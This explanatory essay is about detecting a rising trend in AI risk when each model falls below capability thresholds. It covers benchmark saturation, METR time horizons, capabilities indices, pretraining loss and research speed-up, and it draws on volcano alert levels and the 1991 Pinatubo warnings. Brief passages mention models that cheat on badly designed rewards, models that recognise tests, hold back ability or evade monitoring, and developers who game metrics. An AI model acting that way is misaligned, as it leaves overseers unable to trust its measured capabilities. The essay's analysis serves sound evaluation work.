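# How to warn of a rising trend in AI risk when no single model crosses a threshold

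## Why tests of single models can miss a rising risk

Before AI developers release a new model, they test whether it could help someone do serious harm, for instance by giving a beginner the skills to make a biological weapon. They also test whether it could take over so much of their own research that AI would advance faster than people could check it. Most of these tests assess one model at a time. The developer or an outside evaluator measures what the model can do and reports whether it has reached a level fixed in advance.

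Suppose an evaluator tests five models in a row against the same risk threshold, and each falls short of it but comes closer than the one before. The reported result is the same all five times, so someone who reads only that result can't tell that the risk has been growing.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went through something like this in 2026. In February, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below its threshold for automating AI research. It published this verdict in the model's system card, the document a developer issues alongside a new model. In September, it gave the same verdict on a stronger model in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, under a rewritten threshold. On 10 November, it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. An outsider who had followed only the verdicts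 would have seen two findings that the threshold had not been met, followed by one that it had.

### How a capability threshold works

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) defines capability thresholds as levels of performance that trigger specific safeguards. Older industries usually set limits on risk itself. US aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers have mostly not set such limits, and instead use what a model can do as a stand-in for how much harm it might cause.

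A company tests a model against a threshold, and its conclusion determines which safeguards are required. For Claude Opus 4.6, the research threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company tested the model on sets of short technical tasks and surveyed 16 of its own employees, none of whom thought the model could do that job. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. If it had concluded otherwise, it would have had to make a reasoned case that it had found and reduced the risks of a model pursuing its own goals, and to keep the model under a set standard of security.

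*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the same logic as an if-then rule. If a measure of risk reaches a set value, the safeguards must reach a matching standard, and a developer that cannot meet the standard should pause. Thresholds are worth keeping because a developer that commits itself before it sees the results has less room to argue its way out afterwards. But whether each model crosses a threshold is, on its own, a poor guide to how risk is changing across a series of models.

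### What the verdict leaves out

Every model on the same side of a threshold gets the same result. With one limit, a model a fifth of the way there and a model just below it are both reported as "below". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a single limit on risk sorts cases into two tiers, while several limits set at different levels allow a graded response.

A report that a threshold has not been crossed can hide how close the measurement is, so nobody is prompted to start preparing. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 considered whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress. This is a rate threshold, a trigger set on how fast capabilities improve rather than on what one model can do. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the public version put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two, while the central estimate in the private version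 was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

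The baseline for comparison can also move. Developers often assess marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues list the baselines in use: human performance, some earlier state of the world, a competitor's model, or the developer's own previous model. When the baseline is the previous model, each release resets it. If every new model adds ten per cent to the risk and the evaluator regards ten per cent as small, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times what it was at the start, even though every reported increase has been small. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

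*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that judging each release against a shifting baseline could let total risk grow exponentially, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that it can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. The comparison is still useful, because a developer deciding on a release needs to know what that release would change, but developers also need a fixed baseline.

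A capability threshold that stays where it was set provides a fixed point of comparison, but the surrounding judgements can still drift. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned partly that it had rated an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions), and that Opus 5 showed nothing newly concerning. In September it supported its low rating for automated research partly by noting that Mythos 5.1's effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". That is reassuring only if the trend is, because a model can look unremarkable while keeping up with a steep trend. Two months later, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

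Safeguards also take time to develop. Stelling and colleagues point out that capabilities may arrive before adequate safeguards exist, and that developers tend to promise to develop protective measures instead of specifying them in advance. Meanwhile, new models come quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimates the time horizon of models, which is the length of task they complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Over those two and a half months, its estimate rose from about five hours to about twelve.

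Suppose a capability doubles every four months and the safeguard against it takes nine months to put in place. A model at half the threshold passes, but its successors will reach the threshold in four months, five months before a safeguard started now would be ready. To be ready on time, the developer would have had to start when its best model was at about a fifth of the threshold, which no evaluator would have called a close case.

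Developers can choose to prepare in response to a trend, before they conclude that any model has crossed a threshold. After Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every more capable model, to the standard its research threshold would require. It no longer wanted compliance to depend on difficult, subjective judgements about whether a model had crossed that threshold.

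Judging whether a model was dangerous had become difficult because the tests had become too easy. Evaluators often rule out a danger by testing a simpler task, on the assumption that a model that cannot do the simple task cannot do the dangerous one either. A model that fails is probably safe in that respect, but a model that succeeds may or may not be dangerous. Once every new model succeeds, the test can no longer distinguish between them, and evaluators call it saturated.

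Anthropic could rule out the research threshold for a model that scored below certain levels, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. The company relied instead on staff impressions and its survey, and wrote that ruling the thresholds out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Some surveyed staff thought the model would already meet the threshold with powerful enough supporting software. On computer security, where the policy set no formal threshold, Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on one standard benchmark, and Anthropic said it could no longer use its current tests to track progress.

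Outside measurements had the same problem. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval for the model's twelve-hour time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. An evaluator with a threshold at 24 hours could not have said with any confidence whether the model was above or below it. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure".

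Saturation seems to be the worst of these problems. A developer can report the score with the verdict, keep one baseline fixed and start its safeguards early, but these steps all depend on a score that still measures capability. The trend is also hardest to read when models are nearest the threshold, which is a reason to start reporting it well before then.

### How volcano observatories describe a rising risk

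Volcanologists have spent about forty years working out how to report a danger that is growing but may come to nothing. Before many eruptions, magma moving underground sets off small earthquakes, makes the ground swell and releases gas. Observatories track these signs with instruments, and when activity rises above the usual level for a particular volcano, they call it unrest. They need this comparison because a volcano at rest is seldom completely still. The US Geological Survey counts steaming and some earthquakes as typical background. Unrest can end in an eruption within days, last for years or fade away.

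A volcano observatory tells others about current conditions by assigning an alert level, one step on a short ranked scale. *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) traces these scales to the 1980s and to Mount St. Helens in Washington State, where scientists accurately warned of 19 out of 21 explosions, some three weeks ahead. In 2006 the five US observatories replaced three separate scales with one. Its terms partly mirror those of US storm and flood warnings, according to a column in the Hawaiian news outlet Big Island Now. The definitions below follow the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes*.

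| Level | Meaning | Meaning after a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Typical background activity, no eruption | Activity has ceased and the volcano is back at its background |
| Advisory | Unrest above the known background | Activity has dropped significantly, but the observatory is watching for a renewed rise |
| Watch | Heightened or escalating unrest and a greater chance of eruption, at an uncertain time; or an eruption with limited hazards | No separate meaning |
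| Warning | A hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected | No separate meaning |

Scientists can raise the level twice on this scale without knowing whether an eruption will come. For an advisory, they need only show that activity exceeds the background. For a watch, they must judge that an eruption has become more likely, but they don't need to know when it would happen. According to Big Island Now's *Hawai'i Volcano Blog*, scientists raised Mauna Loa in Hawaii to advisory on 2 July 2019. It did not erupt until November 2022.

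That advisory was correct when the observatory issued it, and would have been correct even if Mauna Loa had gone quiet again, because it described the volcano's current state and did not predict an eruption. Anyone with the instrument readings can check at once whether a volcano is more active than usual, but checking a prediction that it will erupt by Friday has to wait until then. USGS's *Alert Level System* describes the scale as a way of "characterizing conditions", and Fearnley and Beaven note that US levels are based on current activity and give no advice on what to do.

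USGS alert levels don't completely separate observation from forecasting, since "imminent" and "increased potential of eruption" are both forecasts. USGS also forecasts in the text attached to each notice, which describes hazards and likely outcomes and leaves room to express doubt. Some volcanologists want more explicit forecasts. Fearnley and Beaven cite Papale, who wants to replace alert levels with probabilities, arguing that these give officials a more realistic picture. That argument is strong where scientists can estimate the probabilities well, but it is weaker for AI because the tests are becoming less useful.

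An AI evaluator could similarly describe the current state by reporting that no model has crossed the threshold, but that capabilities are now doubling in half the time they took last year. That report would remain true even if progress stalled a month later. A threshold verdict also describes a current state, but only that of a single model, while a volcano alert level covers the whole volcano and how its activity has changed.

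Evaluators might borrow a category from the separate colour code for aircraft. The Alaska Volcano Observatory lists a volcano as "unassigned", rather than green, when it has too few ground instruments to establish that the volcano is at its background level. A developer whose tests have saturated similarly lacks the evidence to report "normal", but readers can easily take "below the threshold" to mean that.

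AI differs from volcanoes in two ways that limit the comparison. A volcano has a background level of activity to return to, but AI capabilities have climbed year after year, so an evaluator would have to define the background as a usual rate of improvement and look for departures from it. A developer can also slow its own work, while an observatory can't slow a volcano. This makes a warning more useful, but it also gives the developer a motive to delay issuing one.

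The best-known case of scientists raising alert levels in time is the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, in the Philippines. The earthquake in L'Aquila, in central Italy, killed more than 300 people in April 2009 after months of smaller shocks. Officials had reassured residents when they could have told them that the danger was higher than usual but still uncertain. The case is relevant to warnings because officials could have said this without predicting the date of the earthquake, which nobody could have done.

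## Measuring the trend and estimating the time left

To report that AI is improving faster than usual, an evaluator needs a measurement that stays comparable across models, ideally over several years. Most benchmarks saturate sooner than that, so evaluators have instead measured the length of task a model can complete, combined many benchmarks into one index, and tracked how well models predict text. Developers also try to measure how much AI speeds up their own research. The same year of progress can look fast on one measure and almost flat on another.

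### Time horizons

METR builds its time horizons from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and averages the times of the successful attempts to get each task's length. It then has an AI model attempt every task six times, and software scores each attempt as a success or a failure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

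Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and α and β are numbers fitted to the model's results. Each time the task length doubles, the left side of the equation falls by β. The 50% time horizon is the length at which p equals one half, which makes the left side zero, so log₂(t) = α ÷ β.

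A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, so a model's chance on any one task may be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

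The horizon also depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of more than ten hours at 50% success but only about an hour at 80%. An evaluator worried that a model could complete a dangerous task once in several tries should look at the 50% figure. If the danger requires a long chain of steps that must all work, the 80% figure is probably the better guide.

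*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the horizon was doubling about every seven months. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* still gave that figure in February 2026. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in their update of 20 November 2026, which means the horizon grows tenfold in a year rather than about threefold.

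METR needed the update partly because its tasks had become too short. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer and open-ended tasks that call for judgment.

Models did worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train a model intensively on coding because software can quickly check the answer, but there is no quick way to check whether a model has chosen a promising research direction.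 The 3.6-month figure is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI could do a researcher's whole job.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes this objection further with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI work inside the two companies. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a capabilities index. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is unsurprising, because METR had already found that models do much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests score it. The conversion from index scores also adds error.

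A constant gap would not change the doubling time, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. This finding is more troubling for anyone who relies on the trend, though it covers only four months at one company.

The doubling time changes little when people reanalyse METR's own data. METR treats the length of each task as exact, but that length often comes from a few human attempts. Nguyen and Fithian note that for 29% of tasks METR had to use an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

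ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If so, those tasks are longer than METR's records suggest, and the horizon has grown faster than it appears.

Nguyen and Fithian found another problem when they examined how difficult tasks of different lengths are for AI models. Between about two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore reflected much less improvement than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold increases. An evaluator who compares today's pace with the pace when models were crossing this range will overstate the earlier pace and could miss an acceleration since. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length, so the problem affects recent models less.

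### Capabilities indices

A capabilities index deals with the short life of individual benchmarks by putting many of them on a single scale. Epoch AI has the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, and Anthropic keeps an internal version called the AECI. Both use item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who took different tests. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark by finding the values that best fit the models' benchmark scores.

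An evaluator can put an old benchmark on the same scale as a much harder new one, even if every new model passes the first and every old model fails the second, as long as some models in between were tested on both. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's version of the index, notes that a model doesn't need a result on every benchmark to receive a score. The evaluator can therefore continue the same series by adding harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate.

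Most people can picture a task that takes a month, but a score of 180 points has no meaning outside the index. It is therefore hard to say which score would correspond to a danger such as automated AI research. The index is more useful for noticing that the pace has changed.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did over the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up that year, but by 40% and starting in October, six months later.

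The choice of benchmarks can determine whether an acceleration appears. Todd looked at Claude Mythos Preview shortly after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. On Anthropic's index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch's index, but they were converted from Anthropic's scores, so they weren't an independent check. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contained more coding and more tasks that require a model to act by itself, and that these matter more for automating AI research.

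Todd also warned against reading a trend into one model. Mythos might have been a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the index, or it might have used an unusually large amount of computing power that it could not keep increasing. Todd suggested waiting to see whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR later confirmed an acceleration at Anthropic, with the AECI as its public evidence. Waiting was a reasonable way to decide whether to believe in an acceleration, but the developer loses those months of preparation. An evaluator should probably report a single reading above trend without waiting, make clear that it is only one reading, and say which later results would confirm an acceleration.

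### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as coding problems and the developer rewards success. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen after pretraining alone.

To calculate the loss, the developer averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. Perplexity expresses the loss in another form. A model that gave every correct piece a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were always choosing between four equally likely options.

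On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, including an unreleased one. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the losses of Anthropic's models and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it would make a poor limit by itself.

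机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, gives Pachocki's reasons. Loss reflects broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark. It might give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet. It's also available before reinforcement learning begins, so it is the earliest of these signals.

Kaplan's main objection was that loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. The report gives these examples from Kaplan's figures:

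| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model. An evaluator who watched only loss would also have missed the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's losses changed little in the almost three years between those models, although its models improved greatly.

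A falling loss can also overstate progress. METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about four to ten times faster since early 2026 than before, without a matching acceleration in the ECI. Loss and ability are clearly related, but an evaluator can't convert one into the other at a fixed rate.

Readers also can't compare the OpenAI and Anthropic losses in the table with each other, because companies test on different text and divide it into pieces differently, and both affect the loss. Mowshowitz suggests following each company's own losses over time instead. That also needs some care, because OpenAI acknowledged that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

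Kaplan's other objections concern what developers would do if loss became a limit. Developers could make a model's loss look worse than it should, for instance by changing the last part of pretraining, and give up almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower a score on a capabilities index, by contrast, they would have to weaken the product or lie about it. They could also turn to heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers might use the delay to find better training methods.

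These are good reasons not to base a limit on loss alone. They count for less against using loss as a warning sign, since a developer gains little by distorting a number that nobody restricts. Kaplan would keep loss for early warning and also track three other things: general ability after all training, using an index such as the ECI; how well models evade monitoring; and how much AI accelerates AI research and how involved people remain in it.

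### The pace of research inside a developer

The simplest way to measure how much AI speeds up research is to ask the researchers. In February 2026, the median answer at Anthropic was that Opus 4.6 made staff twice as productive. For Mythos Preview the average answer was four times, and by November staff were informally reporting about a twelvefold gain from internal models. The upward trend is probably real, but the size of each gain is doubtful. Todd cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, and an outside researcher's estimate that the gain from Mythos was 1.6-fold, not fourfold.

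An experiment can avoid relying on impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. The pilot covered only one task, and because it compared two AI models, it doesn't show how much either helped compared with working alone. But if METR repeated the experiment with each new model, it would have a trend that depended much less on staff opinion.

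A report that gives only a figure for researchers' productivity, even an accurate one, will sound more alarming than it should, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of progress.

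Some of these measures could also drift because models that recognise a test might behave better than in ordinary use, or hold back some of their ability. Anthropic ran an automated check for misbehaviour on four recent models, where a lower score is better. The scores improved from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest pretraining, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest. But Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising tests, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement is real. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary. Evaluators who plot such scores over time should also plot test recognition, because rising recognition can produce a trend in the scores even if models' behaviour in ordinary use stays the same.

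### How much time is left

Once an evaluator has a present value, a doubling time and a threshold, the time left is easy to calculate. If the time horizon is h today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be h × 2^(t ÷ d). Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for t gives

time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. For an index that rises by a steady number of points each month, the evaluator divides the points remaining by that number.

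In an invented example, the best model has a horizon of 32 hours, the threshold is 167 hours (about a month of full-time work), and the necessary safeguard takes 12 months to prepare. The threshold is 5.2 times the present value, or 2.38 doublings away. With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, 8.6 months are left, and a safeguard started today would be 3.4 months late. With the older figure of seven months, 16.7 months are left, and the safeguard would be ready 4.7 months early. A safeguard started today would be ready in time only if the doubling time is at least about five months.

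The present value is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The next table includes this error, on the assumption that the threshold stays at 167 hours of real work.

| True present horizon | Time left if doubling takes 3.6 months | Time left if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hours | 12.9 months | 25.0 months |
| 32 hours | 8.6 months | 16.7 months |
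| 74 hours | 4.2 months | 8.2 months |

Three of the six combinations leave less than the 12 months needed. An evaluator in this position can only say that it may already be too late, but that is enough to justify starting. If the developer waits for better measurements, it will have less time left.

METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 covers more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the latest pace. Part of the error would cancel out if the evaluator measured the threshold on the same tasks as the model, since a mistake that multiplied both by the same factor would not change their ratio. Thresholds that describe a real-world ability don't have this advantage.

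The present value should also come from the developer's strongest model, released or not. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the AECI, while Fable 5.2, its best released model, scored 179.4. 机器之心 also reports that an internal model from August scored 175.8, so the internal models gained about 3.5 points a month. At that rate, an outsider who tested only released models would have been about two months behind.

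The formula also gives the horizon at which preparation should begin. If preparation takes 12 months and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the developer has to start when the horizon reaches about 17 hours, a tenth of the threshold. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the developer can wait until it reaches about 51 hours. By coincidence, 17 hours is close to the point where METR's earlier tasks stopped giving reliable measurements.

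All these calculations assume that the doubling time stays the same. If each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the example would leave 7.4 months instead of 8.6. The difference is modest over two or three doublings but becomes large over a longer period. If the pattern continued, the horizon would become infinite after 18 months. That is impossible, so the pattern must break before then, but the evaluator can't tell from the curve alone when it will.

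### The failure forecast method

Volcanologists have tried to make use of curves that run off to infinity. In *A method for prediction of volcanic eruptions* (1988), the geologist Barry Voight proposed what became known as the failure forecast method. The idea is that rock under growing strain gives way faster and faster until it breaks, and that the signals from a volcano may speed up in the same way. If R is the rate of a signal, such as the number of earthquakes a day, then the method assumes that

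rate of change of R = A × R^α

where A and α are numbers fitted to the data. When α is 1, R grows exponentially, like METR's time horizon. It never becomes infinite, so the forecaster has to supply a threshold to get a date. When α is greater than 1, R becomes infinite at a definite time, and the forecaster takes that as the likely time of the eruption.

Forecasters often set α to 2, because 1 ÷ R then falls in a straight line that they can extend to zero. Suppose a volcano has 10 earthquakes a day, and ten days later it has 20. 1 ÷ R has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05, so the line will reach zero in another ten days. An exponential curve through the same two points would predict 40 earthquakes a day by then, and no eruption date. The two curves are hard to tell apart early on, when a warning would be most useful.

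The method has done better in hindsight than in practice. Boué, Lesage and colleagues, in *Real-time eruption forecasting using the material Failure Forecast Method with a Bayesian approach* (2015), noted that most earlier studies had used the complete run of signals before an eruption, which no forecaster has at the time. They simulated real-time forecasts of explosions at Colima, a volcano in Mexico. When the earthquakes sped up in a single phase, the method gave accurate and reliable forecasts after about 80% of the run had passed. It was harder to apply when activity sped up more than once. The method also gives false alarms when unrest accelerates and then dies away.

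So if the signals ran for ten days, a reliable date would arrive with about two days left. That may be enough time to evacuate a village, but if an AI safeguard takes a year to put in place, the decision to start must come while the curve is still ambiguous. METR tried fitting a curve of this kind to its time horizons for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, but an exponential fit much better, which is some reason to prefer the simpler formula. That comparison predates the later acceleration, so evaluators should repeat it as new models appear.

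### How AI forecasts have fared

Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. At the start of 2026, the trend since 2019 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and gave a median forecast of 24 hours. About a month later, after METR measured Opus 4.6, Cotra judged that forecast much too conservative.

Other forecasts look too fast compared with work inside AI companies. Naam also checked *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. The horizons it implied at 80% success were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's.

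If Naam's comparison is right, a forecast can underestimate AI on benchmark tasks and still overestimate how much ordinary research AI can do unaided. An evaluator whose threshold concerns such research therefore has reason to expect more time before a model crosses it than the benchmarks suggest.

On benchmark tasks, the doubling time has roughly halved since March 2025, so anyone who extended the old trend overestimated the time left. Relying on an older, slower trend because it has a longer record is riskier than it looks. In the invented example, a developer who trusted the seven-month figure could wait 4.7 months before starting on the safeguard. If the true doubling time was 3.6 months, the safeguard would be ready, after that wait, about eight months after the model crossed the threshold.

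## Pinatubo 1991: a warning that depended on a trend

Mount Pinatubo is on the island of Luzon in the Philippines. By 1991 it had been quiet for about 500 years, and many people nearby did not know it was a volcano. Wolfe and Hoblitt's *Overview of the Eruptions* reports that more than 30,000 people lived in villages on its slopes. About half a million lived on the plains around it. Clark Air Base, where the US Air Force had thousands of staff, was within 25 kilometres of the summit.

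On 15 June 1991, Pinatubo produced one of the largest eruptions of the twentieth century. Scientists had begun monitoring it only ten weeks earlier, and for most of that time they could not say whether it would erupt. Even so, more than 60,000 people left before the worst of the eruption. The scientists' warnings included an alert level that described what could happen if the volcano's activity kept increasing.

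### The first signs

In July 1990 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck about 100 kilometres from Pinatubo. A few weeks later some of the Aeta, the mountain's indigenous people, reported rumbling, cracks in the ground and a landslide. Sister Emma Fondevilla, a nun who worked with them, took the report to the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS), which sent a team. The team saw steam in a place long known for it, and blamed the landslide on aftershocks and heavy rain. On 6 August they wrote to the provincial governor that the event was "not related with any volcanic activity".

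According to Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, this reassured residents, although they went on feeling earthquakes for weeks after the team had left. The team had checked whether the site looked unusual at the time, but they could not tell from one visit whether activity was increasing.

On 2 April 1991, steam exploded from a line of vents 1.5 kilometres long. Sister Emma went back to PHIVOLCS the next day. Its scientists installed seismographs and recorded more than 200 small earthquakes in the first 24 hours. They recommended that everyone within 10 kilometres of the summit leave, and about 5,000 people did.

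Nobody knew whether 200 earthquakes a day was unusual for Pinatubo, because nobody had measured them there before. The scientists asked the Aeta, who said nothing like this had happened in their memory or their oral traditions. Their account was the only baseline available, but it was enough to show the volcano was more active than it had been for decades.

A team from the US Geological Survey joined PHIVOLCS in late April. They considered three possible causes: hot water underground, movement on ordinary faults, or magma. They could not tell from the earthquakes which was correct. Most came from about five kilometres north-west of the summit, in an area with young faults, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout May. Large volcanic systems in Italy, California and Papua New Guinea had produced similar earthquakes for years without erupting.

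Sulphur dioxide was better evidence, because large amounts of it usually come from magma. On 13 May the scientists measured about 500 tonnes a day from a helicopter, though the rotor interfered with the instrument. By 28 May the figure was more than 5,000. *Monitoring Sulfur Dioxide Emission at Mount Pinatubo* (Daag, Tubianosa and colleagues) explains that the first measurement pointed to magma and that the tenfold rise suggested the magma was climbing. Emissions did increase, but later analysis offered another possible explanation, that groundwater had been absorbing the gas and more escaped as the water boiled away.

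On 19 May the team received a fax from an overseas colleague who had analysed some of the early earthquake recordings. He thought the earthquakes resembled ordinary fault activity and advised that "the swarm itself is not very dangerous, although close watching is necessary". The team set this advice aside because they also had the gas measurements. Punongbayan and colleagues write that the advice could have been disastrous without those measurements, since people in the Philippines often defer to foreign experts.

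His reading was reasonable for someone who had only the earthquakes. Harlow, Power and colleagues write in *Precursory Seismicity and Forecasting of the June 15, 1991, Eruption* that the team had considered the same explanation, and that even with the gas data they put the chance of an eruption at very roughly 50% until the end of May.

### The five alert levels

The scientists concluded that they could not promise to predict an eruption. Instead, on 13 May they introduced five alert levels, which they had adapted from schemes for other volcanoes.

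| Level | Signs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | Quiet background | No eruption in the foreseeable future |
| 1 | Low-level earthquakes or other unrest | Magma, faults or hot water could be the cause; no eruption is imminent |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with positive evidence of magma | Magma has probably moved in and could eventually erupt |
| 3 | Fairly high and increasing unrest, including many shallow earthquakes, faster ground movement and more gas | An eruption is possible within two weeks if the increase continues |
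| 4 | Intense unrest, including continuous tremor or many earthquakes of a type linked to fluid under pressure | An eruption is possible within 24 hours |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress |

They started at Level 2. The wording for Level 3 was "If trend of increasing unrest continues, eruption possible within 2 weeks". This is a conditional warning, which describes what may happen within a given time if a named trend continues. Like the advisory for Mauna Loa, it would still have been correct if the volcano had gone quiet the next day, but it also gave officials a period to plan around.

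Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues explain in *People's Response to Eruption Warning* that the time periods stood for a shrinking margin of safety. At Level 2, the scientists thought an eruption within two weeks was unlikely. At Level 3, they could no longer say that, but they still thought an eruption within 24 hours was unlikely. At Level 4, they could no longer say that an eruption within 24 hours was unlikely.

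Officials could compare these margins with their preparation time, the time between deciding on a protective measure and having it in place. A hospital that needed ten days to move its patients had to start by Level 3, because Level 4 might leave it only a few hours, while a family with a truck could wait longer.

Level 3 required unrest to be both high and increasing, so the level stayed at 2 throughout May, when earthquakes were frequent but steady. Gas emissions were rising fast at the time, but the scheme had no numerical limits and no rule for how many signs had to be present, so the scientists had to use their judgement.

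On the evening of 3 June, the scientists discussed going to Level 3 because earthquakes and ash were both increasing. The volcano had been "teasing" them for weeks, so they waited to see whether the increase would last. They raised the level two days later. The first large explosion came on 12 June, so the wait had used up almost a quarter of the remaining time.

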